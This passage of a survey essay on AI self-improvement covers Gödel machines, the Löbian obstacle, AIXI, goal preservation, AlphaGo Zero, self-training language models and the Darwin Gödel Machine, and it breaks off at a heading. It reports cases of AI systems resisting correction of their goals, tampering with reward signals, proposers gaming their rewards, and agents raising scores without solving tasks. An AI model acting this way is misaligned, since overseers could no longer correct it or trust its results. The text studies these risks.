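The rewrite is worth making in all three cases. The time used by the search doesn't count against it, because that time has already passed when the machine finds the proof. But a machine that never searched for proofs would earn 1,000 points, more than the last machine gets. The machine can therefore make only optimal rewrites and still do worse than a program that never tried to improve itself.

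The theorem does rule out a different mistake, which is switching to one rewrite when waiting for a better one would earn more points. Suppose that at 2,000 seconds the searcher is sure to find, within another 1,000 seconds, a rewrite that cuts each task to two seconds. Waiting would then earn 3,500 further points, compared with 1,580 for switching at once. If the machine's axioms are true, it can't prove that switching at once is better, so it keeps searching.

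Schmidhuber also allows the machine to change its hardware. A machine that will run for 100 years might prove that it should spend 10 of them building a faster computer. If it gets no reward during the work and twice its original rate afterwards, it ends up with 180 years' worth of reward instead of 100. With only 15 years left, it would get 10 years' worth instead of 15, so it should keep its existing hardware.

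### How long the proofs might take

Schmidhuber shows that the Gödel machine's initial proof searcher is optimal in its order of running time, meaning it takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable method would need. This does not guarantee that the machine will improve quickly, or at all, and the constant can be enormous. The searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs, giving each a share of time that depends on the program's length. If there are two possible instructions at each position, a program of 100 instructions gets one part in 2<sup>100</sup> of the time, or about one part in 10<sup>30</sup>. A proof that this program could produce in one second might take the searcher about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years.

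The machine can in principle speed up its own searcher, which Schmidhuber regards as its great advantage over earlier methods with fixed searchers. But it must first use the slow searcher to find a proof that the change is useful. Programmers could help by adding useful theorems to the axioms, though he leaves open which ones.

Some good rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a certain rewrite is useful may be one of them. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this because, if there is no proof, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, because engineers adopt most software changes after testing them, without a proof that they will help. A Gödel machine would have to pass up any of those improvements it couldn't prove useful.

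The hardest part is probably describing the world in axioms. Schmidhuber gives the example of a household machine that finds the fridge empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. He thinks it could easily prove that it should go shopping at once and work out the details of the route later. Yet even this proof needs axioms about shops, hunger and the way there. Probabilities help, because the machine only has to prove that the *expected* result is better. But to improve itself as an AI researcher, it would need axioms that imply one training method will probably produce a better model than another, and no such theory exists. Automated theorem provers have improved greatly since Schmidhuber wrote, but they don't supply these axioms.

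Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems have given up its guarantees and use statistical estimates and tests instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that relies on tests rather than proofs. Zhang and colleagues also prove that their own self-simulating program is equivalent to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine in the rewrites it makes, so his optimality theorem applies to it too, but the equivalence doesn't provide a faster way to find proofs.

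### The Löbian obstacle

A self-improving system has to trust the versions that come after it. In the terminology of LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an agent "tiles" itself when it creates a similar or slightly better version, which does the same in turn. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that an agent that relies on proof has trouble doing this, a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky announced a draft of their work in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

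Suppose an agent controls a reactor and acts only after proving, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same system. It can't predict the successor's actions, but it knows that *T* will prove each of them safe. To approve the successor, it has to infer that an action is safe from the fact that *T* proves it safe.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules out that step in general, even though the step looks trivial. The theorem says that if a system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true", then *T* can already prove *X* itself. Suppose *T* could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove "if *T* proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", and by Löb's theorem it could also prove 2 + 2 = 5. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is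 true.

The agent could still approve each of the successor's actions by proving for itself that the action is safe. But it would then have to do the successor's reasoning in advance, so it would gain very little from building something more capable.

It could also give the successor a weaker system. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that everything *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, and build *T*<sub>2</sub> from *T*<sub>1</sub> in the same way, and so on. An agent with *T*<sub>1</sub> can trust a successor with *T*<sub>0</sub>, and an agent with *T*<sub>2</sub> can trust one with *T*<sub>1</sub>. But each generation can prove less than its parent. An AI that started with *T*<sub>100</sub> and rewrote itself every hour would run out of trusted successors in a little over four days. Its programmers could start with a much higher number, but any number they picked would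 eventually run out.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered replacing the fixed number with a symbol for an unspecified whole number. All generations can then use the same formal system, because a parent trusts its successor's conclusions with the number reduced by one. This removes the visible countdown, but each generation still gets a slightly weaker guarantee than the one before.

Letting an agent trust its successors without limit creates a different problem. Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. Today it proves that tomorrow's version will make sure of this, so it can safely wait. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after, as does every later version, so nobody ever presses the button.

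A more promising approach is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Without certainty, however, small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites.

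The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber argued that the first rewrite can't lead to destructive ones later, because the machine must prove that the rewrite is useful, taking all its later effects into account. But some of those effects depend on what the new version later proves, and the old version can't assume in general that those proofs will be right. The machine may be able to avoid this problem in simple cases. Schmidhuber points out that it only has to work out which option is better, not how good either one is. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one part of the searcher, the machine might be able to show that the new version will find the same proofs sooner. A new version that reasons differently is much harder to justify, and a seed AI would need changes of that kind to become much more intelligent.

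None of this prevents an AI from improving itself. An AI company can test a new model and release it without proving anything about its reasoning. The obstacle limits how safely a system that relies on proof can improve, so it matters more for safety than for whether an intelligence explosion can happen.

### Why AIXI can't represent changes to itself

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. At each step it considers every computable environment, weighted much as in Solomonoff induction, and works out which sequence of actions would bring the most reward. It then takes the first of these actions and repeats the process with its new observations. These calculations need unlimited computing power. A limited version, AIXI(*t*,*l*), considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps, but it may still have to run 2<sup>*l*</sup> programs before each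 action.

AIXI wouldn't be a model of a seed AI even with greater computing power, because the rule that turns its observations into actions never changes. By definition, its actions affect only the environment, and the environment affects it only through what it observes. When AIXI plans a hundred steps ahead, it assumes that the same rule will still be choosing its actions at the hundredth step.

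Suppose AIXI controlled a rover on Mars that could damage its own computer by driving into a rock. It might learn from other collisions that the camera goes dark afterwards. But it couldn't represent the possibility that the collision would change how it chooses its next action, because it calculates that action as if its decision rule still applied. AIXI also considers only computable environments, and its decision rule isn't computable, so no environment it considers can contain an exact copy of AIXI.

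A learning program with a fixed learning rule has the same limitation. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) therefore adds self-modification to the model by giving each action two parts. The first part affects the world, and the second selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function.

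### When a rational agent keeps its goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals. An agent that wants to win at chess has a reason to keep its future self wanting to win, because otherwise it will win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues show that this argument depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

They imagine a chess program that gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, however badly it plays. Suppose its play averages 0.6 a move under the original function, but would average only 0.1 under that function after the replacement. Suppose also that it can make the replacement in the same step as an ordinary move, and that each future reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A constant reward of 1 is then worth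 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, and a constant reward of 0.6 is worth 6. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value keeping the original function and replacing it.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future moves from | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whatever goal it will have then | Either policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
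| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because it will be perfectly satisfied afterwards. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy this, and may be hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to replacing its goal because it doesn't realise that this will affect its play, so it might wreck itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that replacing its goal would yield 0.6 for the current move and 0.1 for each later one, worth 1.5 in total, so it leaves its goal alone.

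Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal starting policy will make only changes that leave its actions optimal by its original goal. It can still rewrite its code, for instance to do the same calculations faster. They note that Orseau and Ring had discussed an equivalent way of valuing the future in 2011, as had Hibbard. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent won't choose to change its utility function, but his agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop this requirement and show that the result holds for every optimal policy, even if the agent breaks ties at random.

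These results replace Yudkowsky's assumption of continuity between an AI's present and future selves with two conditions. The agent must foresee how a change will affect its later behaviour, and it must judge the outcome by its present goal. A real system might easily fail to meet the first condition. The proof assumes the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, and Everitt and colleagues call learning about those effects an important next step. An AI that retrains a large neural network can't predict in such detail how the new one will behave.

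Keeping the original goal also has drawbacks. If the designers specified the goal badly and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they want the agent to learn their values gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may even stop exploring its environment, because exploration usually lowers expected reward in the short run.

A system with a fixed goal can still cheat in some ways. The realistic chess program won't alter its utility function, but it might alter the chessboard software so that it receives high rewards without winning. H59 did something similar in EURISKO when it took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. A Gödel machine whose goal is to maximise a reward signal could validly prove that tampering with the signal would increase its reward, and then do so.

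A realistic agent has a motive to improve itself, since a rewrite that helped it win more games would serve its present goal. But the theorem applies equally to an agent that has run out of useful rewrites and to one that can double its playing strength every day.

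## AlphaGo Zero and language models trained on their own output

Several programs have improved greatly by learning from their own output, without the proofs that a Gödel machine requires. The best known is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in October 2017. It learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any person without studying human games. Language models can also learn from their own answers, but their gains have been smaller and have often stopped after a few rounds. A major difference is that Go has exact rules for deciding who won.

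### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. There are far too many possible continuations for a program to examine them all, so it needs a way to pick out the moves worth considering. AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network that gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with these steps:

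1. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are nonsense.
2. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly or that have looked good so far in the search.
3. The program plays a move that the search has favoured. This is usually much stronger than the network's own choice.
4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
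5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to those from the search, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
6. The new network guides the next searches, and the process repeats.

If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but the search uses 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it, the training target for that move early in a game is 50%. After training, the network will give the move a higher probability in similar positions, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

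Even after training, the network played far better with the search than alone. The final network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

DeepMind also tested whether each new network was an improvement. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest version played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. For its next program, AlphaZero, DeepMind dropped the test and kept training one network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same general method.

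### The size and speed of the gain

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, starting from random play each time.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Layers in the network, in blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match against an earlier version | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

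In 2016, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. It had trained for several months, partly on human games, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after 36 hours of training. AlphaGo Master also learned from human games and beat top professionals 60–0 online.

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) charts the program's rating over the longer run. The rating climbed steeply for the first few days, then more and more slowly, but never clearly levelled off. The program reached the level of Master, whose final rating was 4,858, after about 21 days, and the remaining 19 days added only about 330 points. This figure is approximate because the final ratings allowed more thinking time per move than the chart. A lead of 330 points still means winning about 87% of games, so the later improvement was not negligible.

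The finished program ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, but training needed far more hardware. Each move in the shorter run took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasted around 200 moves, one machine would have needed more than 12 years to play the 4.9 million games, so DeepMind would have needed the equivalent of about 1,500 machines to finish in three days. AlphaGo Zero learned very fast, but it is not an example of an AI rapidly improving itself on one small computer.

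### Why this was weak self-improvement

AlphaGo Zero improved through a feedback loop in which a better network made the search stronger and a stronger search produced better training data. The program became superhuman at Go this way, but this was weak self-improvement because the learning algorithm, search method, network design and rules for deciding the winner stayed the same throughout each run, and the program got no better at designing Go programs.

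People made the improvements to AlphaGo Zero's design, and some were large. Silver and colleagues compared its network with the older design by training both on the same games. A newer type of layer, borrowed from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. Each change added more than the last 19 days of self-play did. A program capable of strong self-improvement would have to find such changes itself.

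DeepMind also gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, an input laid out like the board, and the fact that the game works the same way when the board is rotated or reflected. Before the longer training run, DeepMind used the network from the shorter run to choose better settings for the search. The result of one run therefore improved the method for the next, but DeepMind's researchers set this up, and it happened once.

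Training on human games worked less well than self-play. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in an odd order. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, though human beginners learn them early.

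### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the result as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson had stressed accumulated knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and became stronger as a result. Yudkowsky also understood Hanson to expect an AI to need many specialised parts from other companies, but AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than earlier versions.

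He also emphasised speed. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. They did this without recursive self-improvement, so he argued that AI could make sudden gains even before that process began. He admitted that he hadn't predicted this and had lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and general tool. Computer scientists already had others, such as methods for sorting lists, that were superhuman at particular tasks. He thought solving most problems takes complex combinations of tools, and that a system able to do most of the world's work would need many more tools. He agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across such a broad range of tasks.

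Yudkowsky was right that the result is evidence against human knowledge being a barrier, at least in Go. But AlphaGo Zero could simulate millions of games and get each result immediately, which a company or a chemist can't do with their work. Hanson's reply therefore seems stronger on breadth. Language models have since shown broad ability with a fairly simple design, which fits Yudkowsky's view better, but they acquired that ability from an enormous amount of human writing.

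Neither man could learn much from AlphaGo Zero about the return factor, because the program did no AI research.

### Opponents that exploit blind spots

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned mainly through self-play. An improved version won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. The attacking program was not a strong player in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

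The opposing program won by letting KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then capturing the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. A strong human player learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Researchers later tried several defences, including training KataGo against such attacks, but newly trained opponents still found ways to win.

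The rules of Go correctly determined the winner in all of KataGo's training games, but its self-play opponents rarely or never tried this strategy, so it didn't learn to defend against it. A self-improving system can therefore have a perfect evaluator and still keep serious weaknesses if it doesn't generate the cases that would expose them. Nobody outside DeepMind can check whether AlphaGo Zero had the same weakness, because the company never released it.

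### Language models that learn from their own answers

Most questions people ask a language model have no equivalent of winning a game. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues got around this by using questions with known answers, in a method called STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer and had it try to write reasoning that led there. They then trained the original model on everything they had kept, and repeated the process with the newly trained model.

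On a multiple-choice test of common sense, STaR raised a model with six billion weights to 72.5%. The same model scored 60.0% when it trained only on the answers, and a model about 30 times larger scored 73.0% that way. But people had written all the questions and answers. The filter also let through bad reasoning that ended in the right choice. With five options per question, a model that guesses will be right about one time in five.

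In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta replaced the known answers with the model's own judgement. Their "self-rewarding" model wrote several answers to each request, scored them, and trained to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. It started with some human examples of good answers and of how to score them. Its win rate on a benchmark against GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of this training and 20.4% after two.

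The model also got better at judging, as its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the same two rounds. This comes closer to strong self-improvement than AlphaGo Zero did, because the training improved the evaluator as well as the answers. But the gain in judging was small, and some of the apparent improvement in the answers may not be real. Their average length more than doubled, and another language model decided the win rates. Such judges tend to favour long answers.

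Language models can also imitate AlphaGo Zero's use of search. A model might answer a question 50 times, take the most common answer, and then train to give that answer on the first attempt. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how extra computation can provide training signals through agreement between answers or through verification. Agreement is a less reliable signal than the result of a Go game, because the most common answer may be wrong.

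### Models that set their own problems

STaR still needed people to write the questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement by having one model both propose programming problems and solve them, while a Python interpreter checked its work.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one, with the input 5 and the output 11. The system can make three kinds of problem from it:

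- *Deduction*: predict the output from the program and the input.
- *Abduction*: find an input that makes the program return 11.
- *Induction*: write the program from examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

The model proposes the program and input, and Python runs the program on that input to find the output. Python also checks the solutions. For an induction problem, Python runs the model's program on inputs that the model hasn't seen, so memorising the examples doesn't help.

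The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. It is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise equals one minus the success rate. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver can only just manage, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours problems of moderate difficulty. If the solver gets one of eight attempts right, the proposer receives 0.875, compared with 0.75 for two and 0.5 for four.

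The table shows their results for three sizes of the same coding model. Each overall score is the average of the model's scores on coding and mathematics tests written by people.

| Size of model | Overall score before | Overall score after | Gain in coding | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 7 billion weights | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
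| 14 billion weights | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat the 48.6 scored by the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, though some models trained on human-written mathematics problems did better at mathematics. On problems like those used in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones were still improving.

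This result shows that a model can learn something general by practising on problems it made up, since it improved at mathematics by working on programs. "Zero data" is slightly misleading, because the starting models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, and people chose the types of problem, the rewards and the judge. The larger, more capable starting models gained more, but that doesn't mean the system would keep improving if it ran for longer.

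Later systems changed parts of this design. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses a special prompt to make one model its own challenger. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the proposer uses a search engine, so it can set questions beyond the model's knowledge and check the answers against the search results. R-Zero, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger sets problems meant to be just difficult enough for the Solver.

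R-Zero treats the Solver's most common answer as correct because it has no Python interpreter to check its mathematics. Over three rounds, a model with four billion weights gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, mostly in the first round. As the problems got harder, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

Other systems also stopped improving early. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, reports that its solvers peaked within about 50 training steps and that further rounds added little or nothing. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, both R-Zero and Dr. Zero peaked early and then declined in overall performance.

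One cause is that the proposer learns to exploit its reward. Absolute Zero's proposer tended to produce trivial programs that return their input unchanged. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which the proposer earns its reward with artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing useful. A reward based only on the solver's success rate can't distinguish valuable problems from messy ones, because the rate can be low for either. H59 exploited EURISKO's scoring in a similar way.

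Researchers have tried to prevent this with outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human examples to keep the problems from drifting. This may require little human work, but the loop then depends on people again.

### The gap between judging and producing

A model can improve by filtering its own answers if it judges them better than it produces them. Suppose that a fraction *p* of its answers are right, and that it accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. The fraction of right answers among those it accepts is

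*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *a* equals *b*, this equals *p*, and filtering achieves nothing. Suppose a model gets 40 questions out of 100 right, and accepts all of its right answers and 12 of its 60 wrong ones. It keeps 52 answers, of which 77% are right. If training on these makes the next model right 77% of the time, the first round has raised accuracy from 40% to 77%.

If the new model makes fresh mistakes and again catches 80% of them, it keeps improving. If it makes only the kinds of mistake it can't recognise, like the 12 that passed, it can't filter any of them out and stops improving. The table shows both cases, assuming that each new model is as accurate as its training data.

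| Round | No ability to judge | Catches 80% of mistakes every round | The same mistakes keep passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 40% | 94% | 77% |
| 3 | 40% | 99% | 77% |

Real models seem to behave more like the last column. In 2024, Yuda Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models score their own answers and comparing accuracy before and after discarding the low-scoring ones. With some scoring methods, the gap grew with the computing power used to train the model. There was little or no gap for factual questions, where a model that can't produce the right answer usually can't recognise it either. When the researchers repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell close to zero within two or three rounds.

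The models' answers also became less varied. Each answer was more likely to be right, but a model given many attempts at a question was less likely to get it right at least once. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to give good answers they could already produce. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that calls this "sharpening", and reports that once a model has learned what it can from its data, further training amounts to the model copying itself.

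Models are sometimes no better at checking answers than at producing them. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review and correct its answers to school mathematics problems, without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. This shows that reviewing answers doesn't automatically improve them, but it is poor evidence about present systems, because newer models that reason at length are much better at catching their mistakes.

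The gap is largest where checking is much easier than solving. To set a factoring problem, a model can multiply the primes 83 and 97 to get 8,051. It already knows the factors, but a solver has to search for them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* suggests that the gap may be very small for correcting grammar and even reversed in healthcare, where judging an answer can be harder than giving one.

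The same paper proposes to maintain the gap by passing the solver's improvements on to the proposer and the judge, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and bringing in outside information. More capacity and information require money or effort, so adding them makes the loop less self-contained. In mathematics and programming, however, proof checkers and test suites give a model feedback almost as exact as the wins and losses AlphaGo Zero learned from. AI research is partly like this, since a researcher can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but it is much harder to score decisions about which experiments are worth running.

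### Model collapse

Training on generated data can also make a model worse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The quality of the text fell with each generation. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline "model collapse".

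Language models trained on their own output get worse partly because rare things disappear from the data. Suppose that 1% of the sentences in a collection mention a certain bird, and that a model that perfectly reproduces the collection's statistics generates 100 new sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. In that case, a model trained only on those sentences would have no examples of it, and neither would any later model. Larger samples delay the loss, but each generation also adds its own errors to those it inherited.

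Keeping the original data largely prevents this. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original text in each round. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added each model's output to it, and their language models no longer got worse with each round.

They also proved a result for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight line or plane to data. If each round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it is ten times the original after ten rounds. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

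1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the original, with one term for each round. This comes to 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The contribution of each new round shrinks because it makes up a smaller and smaller share of the data.

Keeping the original data stops the error from growing without limit, but it doesn't necessarily improve the model, and the accumulated data take more computing power to process each time. In a similar theoretical setting, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1% of generated data can stop a model from benefiting as its training set grows.

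These experiments don't rule out self-improvement, because most of them trained on whatever the model produced, good or bad. STaR and Absolute Zero used an outside check to decide which answers to reward. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports research suggesting that self-play collapses by default unless there is control over what enters the training data and the reward is at least partly grounded in reality. Genewein and colleagues think AI companies could overcome a shortage of good data by training on what their systems do in simulations and in the real world, where the results don't depend only on the model's own evaluation.

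An outside check protects only the qualities it measures. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents that learned only from one another gradually lost the safe behaviour their developers had trained into them. A coding test wouldn't detect that loss, so a system could get better at programming every round while becoming less safe.

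## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Test suites can also guide changes to a language model's scaffold. A coding agent is a language model with tools for viewing files, editing them and running programs. If it can edit its own scaffold, it can try to improve itself, and recent agents have done this much more successfully than EURISKO did. Some experiments also measure whether an improved agent is better at making further improvements, which distinguishes strong from weak self-improvement.

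### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer, a method that began with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompted a language model for several better versions and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own source code, and did the same with each new version. To score a candidate improver, they had it work on programs for a sample of tasks and scored the resulting programs.

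With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds. GPT-4 added search methods to it, such as genetic algorithms, which combine parts of the best candidates so far. With weaker models, including GPT-3.5, its average performance fell.

This is a small example of a threshold. With the same starting program and procedure, one model edited code well enough for the improver to get better over successive rounds, and another did not. Gains and losses both compound because each version of the improver makes the next edit. An improver that gets 10% better every round is 61% better after five rounds, while one that gets 10% worse every round has lost 41% of its ability.

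GPT-4 was still far from the takeoff threshold. People chose the tasks and the scoring, and the loop ran for only a few rounds. GPT-4 itself never changed, which is why Zelikman and colleagues said their method was not full recursive self-improvement.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, use coding tests. Their system also borrows from evolution, in that it keeps a growing archive of agents and can build on any of them. On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, it works as follows:

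1. The archive starts with one simple agent, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as if for a software engineer.
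4. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
6. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + *n*) × 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>),

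where *α* is the fraction of tasks it solves and *n* is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent. This proved useful on SWE-bench, where the line of agents leading to the eventual winner twice dropped below the score of its parent. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line.

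The agent can't change the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the tests, or the step in which o1 proposes an improvement.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of shorter programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run. On the full benchmark, most of which the system had not used, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The smaller gain on the full benchmark suggests that some of the 24-point gain on the 50 tasks came from picking agents that happened to suit them.

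A programmer might have suggested many of the changes. The modified agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text, while the original could only overwrite the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. On the same 200 tasks, the best open-source agent that people had built for the same model scored 51.0%, counting only agents whose results the SWE-bench team had checked. So the system roughly caught up with human designers on SWE-bench, starting from an agent that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept simple.

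They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed, known as ablations.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the original agent makes every edit matters most for the seed AI claim. The archive still grows and the coding agents still improve, but the improver stays the same, so this is weak self-improvement. Its gains came early and then tapered off, but it still achieved about three-fifths of the full system's gain (19 of 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of 24 on Polyglot). The rest is evidence of strong self-improvement, because the full system differs only in letting improved agents make the edits.

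Improved agents also broke themselves less often. Over 80 iterations, 51.3% of new agents in the full system (about 41) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (about 26) when the original agent did all the editing.

The comparison has weaknesses. The full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version with a fixed editor, which cost about $10,000. Ten points on Polyglot is only five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviation for the ablations. The difference is probably real, since it appears on both benchmarks, but its size is uncertain.

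The full system needed both self-improvement and a varied archive of agents. A version that always built on its best agent still used improved agents to make the edits, but it scored about the same as a version with a varied archive and a fixed editor.

The model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed task, which might have let an agent memorise answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes and found no sign of this. The agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, so it had learned something more general. But evaluators remained a weak point, because some variants raised their score without solving the task.

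### Hyperagents and the editing of the improver

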